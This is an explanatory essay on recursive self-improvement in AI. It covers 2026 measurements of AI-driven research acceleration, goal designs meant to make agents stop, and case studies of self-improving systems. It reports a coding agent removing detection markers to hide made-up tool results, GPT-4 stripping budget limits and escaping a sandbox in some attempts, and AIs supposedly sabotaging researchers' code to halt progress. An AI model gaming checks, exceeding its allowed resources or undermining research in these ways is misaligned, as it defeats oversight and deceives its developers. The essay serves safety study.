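Whether capability can reach infinity also depends on the scale used to measure it. Jafari and colleagues compare a system's errors on a set of benchmarks with the lowest possible error rate. If that minimum is correct, their scale has a top score, as the 500-task test does, so no system could reach infinity on it. A system might still keep gaining abilities that the benchmarks do not measure.

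Even a valid proof that there will be no runaway in this sense would not rule out very fast growth, because capability that doubled every week would still be finite on any given date.

### What the companies measured in 2026

None of these models reflects the experience of 2026, when AI systems began to do a substantial share of AI research. The most detailed evidence from that year is METR's assessment of Anthropic, conducted between August and October. The evaluators had access to internal data, interviewed about 15 employees and took no payment from the company.

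METR bases its estimate that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), that score has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or to 3.

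The benchmarks consist of well-specified tasks, and METR is unsure how far the results apply to messier work. Anthropic's models are also approaching the top scores on many of these benchmarks, which makes further progress harder to measure.

Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders have to take this largely on trust, because the redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, evidence that would help show whether λ exceeds β. METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it.

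If AI did cause most of the doubling, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026) explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. (Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.) Overall capability depends on both software and the computing power used for training. If only software speeds up, it has to advance perhaps two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Labour is only one input to better software, alongside experiments. If the two matter equally and σ is 1, labour has to increase by the square of the software speedup, or roughly four to nine times.

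Cotra then allows for ideas getting harder to find. A company that advances twice as fast also uses up its easy ideas twice as fast, so its researchers need more and more help to maintain the new pace. Cotra guesses that AI now multiplies research labour at Anthropic by roughly ten. The company's staff have informally reported a figure of about twelve.

This is hard to reconcile with Whitfill and Wu's lower estimate. If σ were close to zero, extra labour could not have doubled the pace without a matching increase in experiments. Either labour can replace computing power more easily than that estimate implies, or Anthropic has also been running many more experiments.

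Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that more experiments explain much of the speed-up. METR is confident that faster growth in *training* compute did not cause the acceleration, but the computing power that researchers use for experiments is separate. A company whose researchers suddenly produce more ideas has a strong incentive to buy more of it. Tadepalli models software progress as proportional to labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45. In this model, doubling the pace takes about 3.5 times as much labour if research compute stays fixed, but only twice as much if research compute also doubles. After including the extra computing power, Tadepalli attributes less than half of the acceleration to AI, whereas METR tentatively attributes 80% to it.

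If AI labour produced most of the speedup, the loop can accelerate further without much new hardware. If Anthropic had to buy computing power to match, each further acceleration will require more chips, and a shortage could slow the loop. Tadepalli's figure depends on how much research compute Anthropic added, which outsiders cannot observe directly.

Forecasters had expected a smaller speed-up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Cotra observes that a naive extrapolation from METR's findings leads to superintelligence within a year, but one doubling of the pace is a weak basis for extrapolation. It could be the start of continuing acceleration, or a single jump from the arrival of good coding agents, followed by a slowdown as the easy ideas run out. Telling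 which would require seeing how the pace changes over several further increases in capability.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report from October, reached a different conclusion about the company's own work. It found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research and development, with AI automating some components while people remained involved.

Google DeepMind's figures on code show that AI can complete most changes and still depend on people. AI completed 91.3% of the company's code changes as of September, according to *AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site Huxiu (虎嗅网). But only 11.9% of the requests to merge code counted as fully autonomous, meaning a person had given fewer than three rounds of instructions. The other 88.1% needed people to set the direction, make repeated corrections or rewrite important parts.

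The article connects this to Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering that the part of a job nobody can speed up limits the speed of the whole. If AI did 80% of a project instantly and people took as long as before on the remaining 20%, the project would finish only five times as fast. Large training runs that take months and data centres that take years to build limit progress in the same way.

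Amdahl's law sets a firm limit only while the slow part stays the same size. At Anthropic, the share of model research and development that Claude leads rose from zero to 26% in six months. The 88% at Google DeepMind was also measured at a single point in time, and in that figure a person who gives three short instructions counts the same as one who rewrites a core module.

On 29 November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described recursive self-improvement as a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). He was using the term loosely, for AI systems that help scientists design, train and debug the next models. His remark seems to contradict the October report, but such help could matter a great deal to particular models without measurably changing the overall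 pace. The pace may also have changed since the report's data were collected. Either way, the remark is weaker evidence than a measurement.

The difference between the companies may be real, since they have different models, staff and amounts of hardware. Because of this difference, a doubling at Anthropic does not yet show a doubling across AI development.

### Whether a limit would come soon enough

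A natural limit can replace a human-set stopping condition only if it arrives before the system becomes dangerous. The growth models cannot show this because none of them includes a danger level. Even if gains of 50, 25, 12.5 and so on never total 100, a system that becomes dangerous at 80 gets there in the third round. Slowing growth may not help either, because in the table's slowest case, software still becomes eight times better in less than five years.

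Physical limits are the most certain and probably the least useful. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, so physics allows human-level intelligence on very little power. A gigawatt would supply 50 million brains, so any physical limit on a large data centre is likely to be far above one person's abilities.

A shortage of computing power for experiments is a better candidate for stopping the loop, because it could slow progress at any level of capability. But Whitfill and Wu's estimates don't settle whether the shortage would be severe, and companies can buy more chips. METR saw no such obstacle in the year ahead. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In early November,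 Anthropic said in its filing to go public that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration due to AI. Cotra reads METR's findings as showing that the company had already crossed that threshold.

The lack of an outside signal would probably hold back some abilities much more than others. Self-training works best where a computer can check the result, and this is true of some dangerous skills, such as hacking, where an attempt to break into a computer system either succeeds or fails. A system could therefore stop improving at judging which research questions are worth asking while it continued to get better at hacking.

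## Whether a goal can tell an AI to stop

If natural limits might come too late, people could try to write a stopping point into the objective. The shop's owner, for instance, could ask for sorting that is twice as fast and no faster. The shop's program starts another round whatever its score, so it would need an extra line of code to check whether it had reached that target. A more capable agent might instead compare many possible actions, including rewriting itself, and take the one it predicts will best serve its goal. Its goal would then help determine whether it starts another round.

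The standard model of such an agent is the *maximiser*. Every outcome has a number, called its utility. The agent takes the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average utility of the action's possible outcomes, weighted by how likely each one is. Saying that a maximiser "wants" something is shorthand for the result of this calculation.

### Why most goals favour self-improvement

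The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro made the best-known argument that the choice of goal hardly matters. In *The basic AI drives*, Omohundro (2008) claims that sufficiently advanced systems of any design will have a "drive" to improve themselves, meaning a tendency that will be present unless designers counteract it. An agent looks for actions that make success more likely, and improving its own software is one of them, because a faster algorithm or a better way of learning helps with everything it does afterwards. This applies whether the goal is playing chess or curing diseases, so designers cannot avoid the drive just by choosing a harmless goal.

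The more work an agent has ahead of it, the stronger its reason to improve itself. Suppose an agent has 100 hours to pack parcels at ten an hour, and each rewrite of itself takes ten of those hours and makes it 20% faster. One rewrite raises the total from 1,000 parcels to 1,080, and four raise it to 1,244. A fifth gains nothing, because the time it takes cancels out the extra speed, and a sixth lowers the total. The deadline therefore gives this agent a reason to stop after four rewrites.

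That calculation assumes rewriting never gets faster, but in recursive self-improvement it does. If each rewrite also speeds up the next by 20%, the rewrites take 10 hours, 8.3 hours, 6.9 hours and so on. Infinitely many would fit into 60 hours, so another one would always be worthwhile. Real gains would presumably shrink at some point, but a deadline does much less to limit rewriting when each rewrite speeds up the next.

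Designers might instead forbid self-improvement. Omohundro calls this hopeless in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a talk based on the paper. If designers block an agent's access to its own code, the agent will treat the barrier as a problem to solve. If they give it an aversion to changing its code, it might build a second system to do the work, or run a new layer of software on top of the old one. This argument assumes an agent already clever enough to find such workarounds, so it does not show that barriers fail against weaker systems.

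The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives a more qualified version in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He agrees that greater intelligence would help with a wide range of goals, but says it also has drawbacks. An agent that can rely on expert advice may need little intelligence of its own. His example from nature is the sea squirt larva, which swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its own brain. He expects the reason to self-improve to be very strong in the special case where an agent has fairly unbounded goals and could become the first superintelligence.

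### An AI that must make exactly one million paperclips

Bostrom argues that giving an AI a goal with a definite end may not make it stop. His 2012 paper uses the example of an AI that has to make 32 paperclips, and his later book *Superintelligence* uses a million. Suppose the AI's utility is 1 if it has made exactly a million paperclips and 0 otherwise. After finishing, it is 99% sure the number is right. A recount that catches and corrects nine out of ten possible mistakes would raise this to 99.9%, a second recount to 99.99%, and a third to 99.999%. Each gain is smaller than the last but still above zero, and the AI gains nothing by stopping, so an AI that maximises expected utility would keep counting.

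Repeating the same count soon stops helping, because a faulty camera makes the same mistake every time. The AI would then need better cameras, independent ways of counting and a better understanding of how its own reasoning could go wrong. So a modest goal can lead back to self-improvement. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group summary of part of Bostrom's book, calls the general problem "infrastructure profusion", in which an AI turns most of the available resources into infrastructure for its goal, at people's expense.

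Bostrom's argument applies only if further checks use up nothing the AI cares about and it has nothing better to do. Suppose its designers add a penalty for using resources, so that each recount reduces utility by as much as 0.05 percentage points of certainty would add. The first recount adds 0.9 points of certainty and the second adds 0.09, so both are worthwhile. The third would add only 0.009, so the AI stops after two. The penalty does not have to be exactly right. If it were a thousandth as large, the AI would stop after five recounts. But it does have to cover everything the AI might use, including work by any other system it sets up.

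A deadline also helps. If the goal is to have exactly a million paperclips at six o'clock today, nothing the AI does after six can affect whether it succeeded, so further checks are pointless. But the deadline doesn't limit what the AI does before six.

Another option is to let the AI stop once it is, say, 99.9% sure. The forum post *A Little Puzzle about Termination* considers the worry that the AI would then have to check whether it really was 99.9% sure, then check that check, and so on. It answers that the AI only has to be that sure and doesn't have to know that it is, just as a thermostat can switch off the heating at 20 degrees without knowing anything about temperature.

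Several commenters on the post saw a more serious problem. An AI that rewrites itself may drop a stopping rule that is coded separately from its goal, because the goal gives it no reason to keep the rule. Making the rule part of the goal gives the AI a reason to keep it, but the AI can then succeed just by becoming certain, so it might alter its own beliefs instead of counting the paperclips.

### Accepting anything good enough

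Designers could also try to build a *satisficer*, an agent that accepts any action that is good enough instead of looking for the best one. *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (Armstrong, 2011) describes one with a target of nine paperclips on average. Once it has a 90% chance of having made ten, it has met its target, so it neither makes more nor keeps recounting the ones it has.

Armstrong objects that a satisficer able to rewrite itself can easily reach its target by becoming a maximiser, since a maximiser with the same utilities does at least as well on average. If a satisficer has an acceptable plan, then becoming a maximiser and carrying out the plan as one is acceptable too. When the plan is complicated and the rewrite is simple, the rewrite may be the easier option.

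A commenter on his post added a case in which a satisficer can meet its target only by becoming a maximiser. A satisficer with a target of nine paperclips appears on a game show that begins with a coin toss. If it loses the toss, it gets eight paperclips. If it wins, the host offers it nine, and if it refuses those it gets ten. A satisficer would accept the nine, so before the toss it can expect an average of 8.5, which is below its target. A maximiser would refuse the nine and get ten, so it can expect an average of nine, which meets the target.

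One reply is that the agent could decide before the toss to refuse the nine, without rewriting itself. It could, but it would then behave just like a maximiser. Another reply is to cap the utilities by counting ten paperclips as worth no more than nine. The average is then 8.5 either way, so the agent has no reason to rewrite itself or to avoid doing so. But it is still a maximiser, and might count its paperclips forever.

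The title of Armstrong's post overstates his argument. He shows that becoming a maximiser is usually among the actions a satisficer would accept, but the satisficer may not choose it. Still, a stopping condition must provide a reason not to continue, and satisficing does not. Another commenter pointed out that a satisficer might build a maximiser to do its work, which could carry on unsupervised after the satisficer was satisfied and stopped. In an improvement loop, that maximiser might be the next version of the system.

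### Sampling from ordinary actions

The definition of a satisficer doesn't specify how it chooses among the actions it would accept. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed an agent that chooses at random, called a *quantilizer*. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that a quantilizer starts with a collection of ordinary actions, weighted, for instance, by how likely a person would be to take each one. It ranks them by expected utility and chooses at random from a top fraction, such as the best 10%.

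Suppose programmers might try any of 1,000 equally likely ways to speed up the shop's sorting, each with a different whole-number proxy score from 1 to 1,000. The top scorer is the checklist method that loses duplicate order numbers, and the other 999 are harmless.

| How the agent chooses | Average proxy score | Chance of the harmful method |
|---|---|---|
| At random from all 1,000 | 500.5 | 0.1% |
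| At random from the top 10% | 950.5 | 1% |
| At random from the top 1% | 995.5 | 10% |
| Always the top scorer | 1,000 | 100% |

Sampling from the top 10% gives up about 5% of the maximum score and makes the harmful method a hundred times less likely than it is with a maximiser. Taylor proved a general version of this. An agent that samples from the top 10% takes each action in that group ten times as often as it would in ordinary behaviour, and never takes the others. Its expected harm is therefore at most ten times that of ordinary behaviour, wherever the harmful actions rank. For the top 1%, the limit is 100 times.

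MIRI argues that this also answers Armstrong's objection. People rarely hand a decision over to a maximiser, so a quantilizer that copies ordinary behaviour would rarely do so either. This is persuasive for an agent that packs parcels, but at an AI company, designing a more capable AI is ordinary work. A quantilizer that draws on what AI researchers normally do would often continue the loop.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilizing to taking an apple at random from a large heap that contains one rotten one, and asks where a trustworthy distribution would come from. The guarantee depends on that distribution, because if ordinary actions are already risky, ten times their risk may be far too much.

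Repetition weakens the guarantee further. If each choice has a 1% chance of harm, an agent that makes 100 independent choices has a 63% chance of making at least one harmful choice, compared with about 10% for ordinary behaviour. Taylor's paper shows that quantilizers do badly in repeated games, which is a concern for recursive self-improvement because it consists of repeated choices. A quantilizer also has no rule for when to stop choosing.

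In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind discusses agents that optimise less strongly. It doubts that companies would accept the loss of performance, and does not expect weaker optimisation to be a cost-effective safety measure. The loss looks small in the table because the scores are evenly spaced. In research, a few ideas may be worth far more than all the others, and an agent that samples from the top 10% would usually miss them.

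The same document also describes restricting how far ahead an agent plans. During training, developers ignore any outcome beyond a set time, so the agent gets no reward for elaborate schemes whose benefits come later. The document cites experiments by Farquhar and colleagues in which this method, combined with feedback on whether an overseer approves of each step, kept language model agents from gaming their score over several steps. The restriction also weakens Omohundro's argument, which relies on the later benefits of self-improvement. An agent trained this way would have little reason to start rewriting itself on its own initiative, but it might still do so if somebody asked.

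### Why an AI might decline to improve itself

Omohundro's talk includes a warning that can support the opposite conclusion. If a change to an agent's software subtly altered its goals, the agent might from then on behave very badly by the standards of its original goals. Bostrom likewise argues that agents generally have a reason to keep their final goals, since an agent that stops pursuing a goal is less likely to achieve it.

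Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024) that the usual case for fearing powerful AI also gives an AI reason not to improve itself. That case holds that a system can combine great ability with almost any goal, that most goals give it a reason to gather resources and protect itself, and that nobody knows how to ensure that its goals match its maker's. None of these premises depends on the maker being human, so an AI that built a more capable successor would risk creating a rival it could not control.

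Salib gives two reasons why an AI may have no advantage over people here, even if it can copy its goal into the successor. If the goal is to maximise the paperclips the AI makes itself, a successor with the same goal will try to maximise its own output and will compete for the same steel. If the goal instead counts everybody's paperclips, the successor may still learn a different goal from the one it was given.

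The second problem is that training rewards behaviour, so a system may learn to pursue something that only coincided with the reward. Salib cites an experiment in which researchers rewarded an AI for opening chests, each of which used up a key. In training there were always more chests than keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When the researchers provided twice as many keys as chests, the AI still collected all the keys it could before opening the last chest. A paperclip AI might similarly have learned to value bending metal, while its successor might find casting more efficient and learn to value that instead. By the first AI's standards, the successor would be a failure. The first AI could not easily copy its values into its successor, because they are spread across billions of numbers that nobody knows how to interpret.

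How sure an AI must be that a successor would share its goal depends on how much of the goal it could achieve by itself. Suppose it could achieve 60% alone, a successor with the same goal would achieve 90%, and a successor with a different goal would achieve none of it. Building the successor is worthwhile only if the chance that it shares the goal is above two thirds. If the AI could achieve just 9% alone, the chance would only have to be above one in ten. An AI that expects its developers to replace it soon may be in that position and have little to lose by taking the risk.

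Salib also has to show that an AI would notice the danger in time. He considers the orders in which AI could gain three abilities: to improve itself, to recognise the risk, and to align a successor with its own goals. Recognising the risk looks easiest, since most people can follow the argument but few can advance AI research. Alignment looks hardest, because there seem to be many more ways to build a capable AI than a capable and aligned one. If the abilities arrive in order of difficulty, an AI would see the danger before it could improve itself, and would wait until it had solved alignment. Salib predicts that, "at least if AIs have their way", progress will level off for a time at roughly human ability.

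The wait might be short if alignment turned out to be easy. Salib answers that people would then probably solve it soon too, and could align AI systems with human values before recursive self-improvement took off.

Even if every AI preferred to wait, competition might push them to continue, as it seems to push companies. Salib thinks AI systems could cooperate more easily than people, because there may be few of them and they might be able to inspect each other's code. He suggests that they could stop people from building better AI by adding bugs to researchers' code or corrupting their data. That would end recursive self-improvement, but people would not have chosen when it stopped, and they would have lost control of their own research.

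### Replies to Salib

An AI could make some improvements before it had completely solved alignment. It could run on faster chips, use better tools or build narrow programs that have no goals of their own. Salib accepts that better hardware is relatively low-risk, though he adds that great speed might itself change what a system prioritises. Small changes could also make the AI better at judging larger ones, for instance by trying to prove that a successor would keep its goals. The danger Salib describes is therefore a stronger reason to avoid sudden, large changes than to avoid improvement altogether.

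An AI also may not care whether its goals continue. Bostrom lists several situations in which an agent would change its own final goals, for instance to persuade others that it will keep a promise, or because storing part of a goal uses more resources than that part is worth. People do something similar when they decide to have a child, knowing that they will come to value things they do not value now. An AI might also aim only to finish its current task, without caring what later systems do. Even if 99 out of 100 AI systems refused to build a successor, the one that agreed would build the next generation.

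The most important reply is that AI systems may do the research because people tell or train them to. Salib's argument is about an AI that decides for itself whether to self-improve. He sets aside systems that have no awareness of their own goals but that people might use to improve AI, though he calls them "a serious danger". He also warns that people could make AI superhuman without any self-improving AI.

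Events since then have been closer to those exceptions than to his main case. Salib was writing when GPT-4 was a leading model, and he noted that it did not seem very good at AI research. By 2026, Claude was leading part of Anthropic's research under human supervision. Claude had not decided that the work should happen, so this does not refute Salib, but it does suggest that an AI's own reasons for or against self-improvement may have little effect while a company runs the process.

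Omohundro's argument is somewhat less relevant for the same reason. A company only needs a model that does the work it is given, whether or not the model has a drive to improve itself. A model's reluctance would matter if the model refused the work or secretly did it badly, but the company could then retrain it or use another model. People decide whether to start another round, and they have their own reasons to continue, such as money and competition.

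### What people can achieve by setting the objective

People can write an objective that gives an agent no reason to continue, by combining a fixed quantity with a deadline and a penalty for using resources. Whether the agent will then stop depends on what it has learned to pursue. The AI that collected useless keys had a clear objective but learned a slightly different one in training. An agent trained on a thousand jobs with deadlines might learn to respect deadlines, or only to make paperclips quickly.

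An objective could also require a pause in each round. Cortese (2014), in *The Maximally Distributed Intelligence Explosion*, proposes that a self-improving AI should have to raise human intelligence to match its own next level before it goes further. The AI would design the test of whether people had caught up, so an AI whose goal favored continuing could make the test too easy.

An objective is more reliable as a stopping condition when a separate program measures the result and shuts down the loop once the system reaches the target. This works whatever the agent is trying to do, provided that the measurement is accurate and the agent cannot fake it or edit the program.

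Even then, meeting the objective ends only the loop it was set for, and people can always set a new one. Once sorting is twice as fast, the shop's owner can ask for it to be four times as fast.

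## Objectives, tests and budgets in systems that already improve themselves

Researchers have already had to choose objectives, tests and budgets for working systems. In *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023) wrote a program that uses a language model to improve other programs, then ran it on its own code. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) let a whole coding agent rewrite itself. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) improves any program that a computer can score. *A-Evolve-Training* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team at Amazon automated the training of a large model.

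| System | What it changes | Who set the objective | Gate | Budget | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Taught Optimizer | The program that asks a language model for improvements | The researchers | The current version picks the candidate with the best test score | A set number of rounds | Better with GPT-4, worse with GPT-3.5 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | A coding agent's own code | The researchers, using public benchmarks | The new agent must run and still be able to edit code | 80 rounds | From 20% to 50% on one benchmark |
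| AlphaEvolve | Any program with a computable score | The user | A scoring function that the user writes | An allowance of computing power | Recovered 0.7% of Google's computing capacity, among other gains |
| A-Evolve-Training | The data and settings for training a model | The researchers, using a public competition | Competition score, with an internal score as a guide | Four rounds, for no stated reason | 0.86, against 0.87 for the best human entry |

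### The Self-Taught Optimizer

Unlike the shop's sorting program, the Self-Taught Optimizer can rewrite the part that produces new versions. It starts with a short program called the seed improver, which takes some code, a function that scores the code, and a language model. The improver prompts the model for several versions meant to be better, scores them and returns the best. In each round, the researchers gave the current improver its own code to improve. The language model never changed, so Zelikman and colleagues do not call this full recursive self-improvement.

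They scored an improver by having it work on solutions to a test problem and measuring how good those solutions became. The main problem used strings of ten zeros and ones. A hidden rule picked out some of the positions, and each string's label recorded whether those positions held an odd or even number of ones. Some labels were wrong, and a solution had to learn from these examples and label new strings.

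With GPT-4, the average score on fresh examples rose over the first few rounds. One improver from a four-round run also beat the seed improver on five other problems without further changes. On 3-SAT, where the task is to find true-or-false values that satisfy a list of conditions, it scored 75% and the seed scored 21%. On another problem, it beat the seed by less than two percentage points.

With GPT-3.5, the average score fell, and only 12% of the 25 runs gained 3% or more. The selection process offered little protection against this. The researchers wrote the scoring function, but the improver applied it and chose the winning rewrite. The next round used whatever the improver returned, even if it was worse than the version it replaced, so a bad rewrite could damage every later choice.

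Zelikman and colleagues limited how often an improver could call the language model and the scoring function. When they did not strictly enforce these limits, most of the generated programs obeyed them at first. But programs that ignored the limits scored better, so the improver selected those. GPT-4 also tended to remove limits from the seed improver's code for "simplification", and in at least one case it tried to set up new access to the language model with a larger budget. The limit on rounds was better placed because it was in an outer loop that the improver did not rewrite.

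The researchers separately tested how often rewrites escaped a sandbox, a restricted environment for running untrusted code. In 10,000 attempts, GPT-4 produced code that bypassed the sandbox 0.42% of the time, compared with 0.12% for GPT-3.5. Adding a warning did not reduce either rate. Both rates are low and the models are old, but the more capable model had the higher rate.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

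Schmidhuber's Gödel machine needs proofs that Zhang and colleagues consider impossible in practice for most changes, so the Darwin Gödel Machine tests its changes instead. It also keeps an archive of past agents, where most improvement loops keep only the current version. Each round has four steps:

1. The system picks a parent from the archive, favouring agents with high scores and few offspring.
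2. The parent reads the logs of its own test attempts, proposes a new feature and adds it to a copy of its code.
3. The new agent attempts ten coding tasks, and then more if it does well.
4. If the new agent runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive.

This gate is very loose. A new agent does not have to beat its parent, because its score affects only its chance of becoming a parent itself. This turned out to be useful, since two of the best agent's ancestors scored worse than their own parents, in rounds 4 and 56. But the loose gate also means the guarantee from the 500-task test does not apply, and the gate could keep accepting new agents forever.

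The researchers ended the main runs after 80 rounds. The run on SWE-bench, a set of programming tasks from real software projects, took about two weeks and raised the best score from 20% to 50%. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The same agent scored 38% on the 50 Polyglot tasks that had guided the search, so the score on those tasks overstated the gain.

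Self-modification made a clear difference, as the gains soon tapered off in a comparison run where the original agent made all the changes. The improvements also carried over to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a language model that the search had not used. Its SWE-bench score rose from 19% with the original agent to 59.5% with the improved one.

People chose the benchmarks, the language model and the number of rounds, and put a time limit on each execution. They also wrote the rules for choosing parents and maintaining the archive, and the agents could not change those rules. Later systems differ on some of these choices. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes a successor called Hyperagents that can edit its own procedure for making modifications. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes another, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by the performance of all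 of an agent's descendants.

In a side experiment, Zhang and colleagues found an agent gaming one of their measures. The objective was to stop the language model from making up tool results. Given a long input, the model sometimes wrote out a command and its supposed output, such as a list of passed tests, without running anything. To detect this, they had the software add markers to its record of every real tool call. A model that imitated the record would copy the markers into its own text, where a checking program could find them.

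Agent 114 in this 150-round run got a perfect score of 2 by removing the markers, although its instructions said not to change them. The language model could still make up results, but without the markers the checking program could not detect them. The next best agent scored 1.67 without cheating. The researchers had hidden the checking program from the agents, and report that this kind of cheating happened more often when it was not hidden.

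### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve's users decide what to improve, and the system searches for a way to do it. The user supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes an evaluator, a function that runs the program and returns one or more scores. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), a later paper on the system's mathematical uses, likewise describes the evaluator as "typically provided by the user".

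In each round, AlphaEvolve takes a program from its database and gives it to Google's Gemini models, along with earlier attempts and their scores. The models generate an edit, which AlphaEvolve applies. It then runs the scoring function and stores the new program with its score. Users can order the tests by difficulty, so that poor programs fail before they use much computing power. They can also have a language model grade qualities that are hard to measure in code, such as simplicity.

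An early use of AlphaEvolve was to improve how Google assigns jobs to machines in its data centres. A machine that has run out of memory cannot take another job, even if its processors are idle. Google ranks the available machines for each job with a short formula, and AlphaEvolve searched for a better formula. To score each candidate, the evaluator replayed past workloads in a simulator. Google then tested the winning formula on recent workloads that the search had not used, and installed it across its data centres. Measurements afterwards matched the simulator's results, with the formula recovering an average of 0.7% of Google's computing capacity.

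This was a fairly safe use of automatic search, because the formula only ranks machines that the scheduling software has already found suitable. A bad formula could waste capacity but could not send a job to a machine unable to run it.

AlphaEvolve also improved the training of the Gemini models it runs on. It found a better way to divide up a large matrix multiplication, which made that operation 23% faster and produced the 1% cut in training time that Whitfill and Wu cite. It also removed some unnecessary bits from a circuit in Google's AI chips. The chip designers confirmed the change was correct, though other design software later found the same saving independently.

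These results make AlphaEvolve part of a recursive loop across Google. Faster training and better chips help Google build the next Gemini, which can then power a better AlphaEvolve. In 2025, Novikov and colleagues described the gains from this feedback as moderate and said each cycle took months. People also controlled the steps in between, from choosing the problems to deciding which results to install.

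AlphaEvolve has since become a core part of Google's infrastructure, according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026). The company regularly uses it to design its next generation of AI chips. In two days, AlphaEvolve found better rules for what to keep in fast memory, a job that had taken people months. In July, Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius (2026) announced in *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud* that outside customers could use it, which means many more people can now set its objectives.

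### A-Evolve-Training

Post-training makes a general language model good at particular tasks. A research team usually spends weeks choosing training examples and settings, running the training, and deciding from the results what to try next. Shi and colleagues had AI agents do all of this for a 30-billion-parameter version of NVIDIA's Nemotron model. The agents worked for several weeks, and nobody intervened between the initial setup and the final submission.

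The objective came from a public competition in which NVIDIA asked entrants to make the same Nemotron model better at logic puzzles that require working out a hidden rule and applying it. NVIDIA's *Lessons From the Leaderboard* explains that entrants could submit only a small set of additional weights and that each answer had to fit within a length limit.

Earlier public demonstrations of automated AI research mostly used models with about 124 million parameters, where an experiment might take five minutes. Agents could repeat a test many times to average out lucky results. At 30 billion parameters, every repeat is another full training run, so the agents had to choose their experiments more carefully. Each round went as follows:

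1. Eight identical agents each started with a fresh copy of a workspace that people had written and checked. One tested the unchanged baseline to show how much scores varied by chance, and the others explored different changes.
2. The agents edited the training code and data, ran the training, fixed any failures and recorded their scores.
3. Another agent summarised the results in a report with fixed headings, one of which compared the system's internal scores with its scores in the competition.
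4. A *meta agent* used the report to write a plan for the next round. The plan included the settings to start from, the ideas to abandon, and how large a gain had to be before it counted as real.

The eight agents kept no memory between rounds, and even a winning version never replaced the original workspace. Agents got the lessons of earlier rounds from the plan and a log of discoveries. Shi and colleagues had first given agents specialised roles and had them build on each other's unfinished work. This failed because unnoticed differences accumulated and made the results hard to compare.

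The system measured progress with a *development score* from its own internal test and a *leaderboard score* from the competition. Over the first two rounds, the scores rose together from about 0.80 to 0.84. In the third round, the agents improved the model's results on equation puzzles, its most obvious weakness. The score on these puzzles had stayed at about 0.65 and rose to as much as 0.82. This raised the overall development score to 0.93, but the leaderboard score only reached 0.85.

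A follow-up experiment gave equation puzzles less weight in training. The model got worse at them on the internal test, but its leaderboard score did not fall. Equation puzzles were therefore not what limited the leaderboard score, although they had looked like the main obstacle.

The meta agent therefore asked the other agents for changes that might lower the development score while raising the leaderboard score, such as rebalancing the types of puzzle in the training data. In the fourth round, the development score fell to 0.89 and the leaderboard score rose to 0.86. This put the system eighth among roughly 4,000 entries on 1 June 2026, when the best human entry scored 0.87.

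By the third round, the development score had become a poor guide to the leaderboard score, rising by 0.09 while the leaderboard score rose by 0.01. This was not drift, because the leaderboard score never fell.

Shi and colleagues regard the change of plan as a discovery, because the system revised what it treated as evidence, but people had prepared for much of this. The meta agent worked under fixed instructions, called a constitution, which it could read but not edit. These already gave the leaderboard score priority and required the meta agent to use any gap between the scores to judge how far to trust the development score. The agents worked out where the gap came from and how to respond. If people had provided only the development score, the third round would have looked like a great success.

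The evidence that the new plan worked is weaker than the evidence that the old measure had failed. NVIDIA notes that repeated submissions could differ by a few points, so luck may explain both the one-point gain in the fourth round and the one-point gap between the system and the best human entry. The meta agent also used leaderboard scores to plan each round, which could have tuned the system to the public leaderboard specifically. NVIDIA did the final scoring on a separate private leaderboard, where an entrant who had been second on the public one finished sixth. NVIDIA's account of the finished competition does not mention A-Evolve-Training. The project's own website, A-EVO Lab's *Autonomous research at frontier scale*, calls the result a "single un-replicated discovery".

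The agents had a lot of freedom in how they trained the model, but people had fixed the base model, the workspace, the evaluation code and the constitution. The loop was also recursive only in a limited sense, because every round returned to the same base model and a better-trained model did not help to train the next one. Only the plan could improve the process from round to round. The same system has since post-trained Nemotron models with 120 billion and 550 billion parameters. These results have no human results to compare with, so they show that the process can run at that scale but not how well it works.

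### What ended the runs

The researchers chose the number of rounds in advance for the first two systems, and AlphaEvolve works within a compute budget. Shi and colleagues do not explain why they stopped after four rounds. The leaderboard score was still rising, and if the score levelled off for two rounds, the constitution called for a different type of change, not a halt.

None of these runs ended by meeting its objective, because the objectives were to raise scores and included no target score. The gates did not end the runs either, since rejecting a proposal does not prevent the next one.

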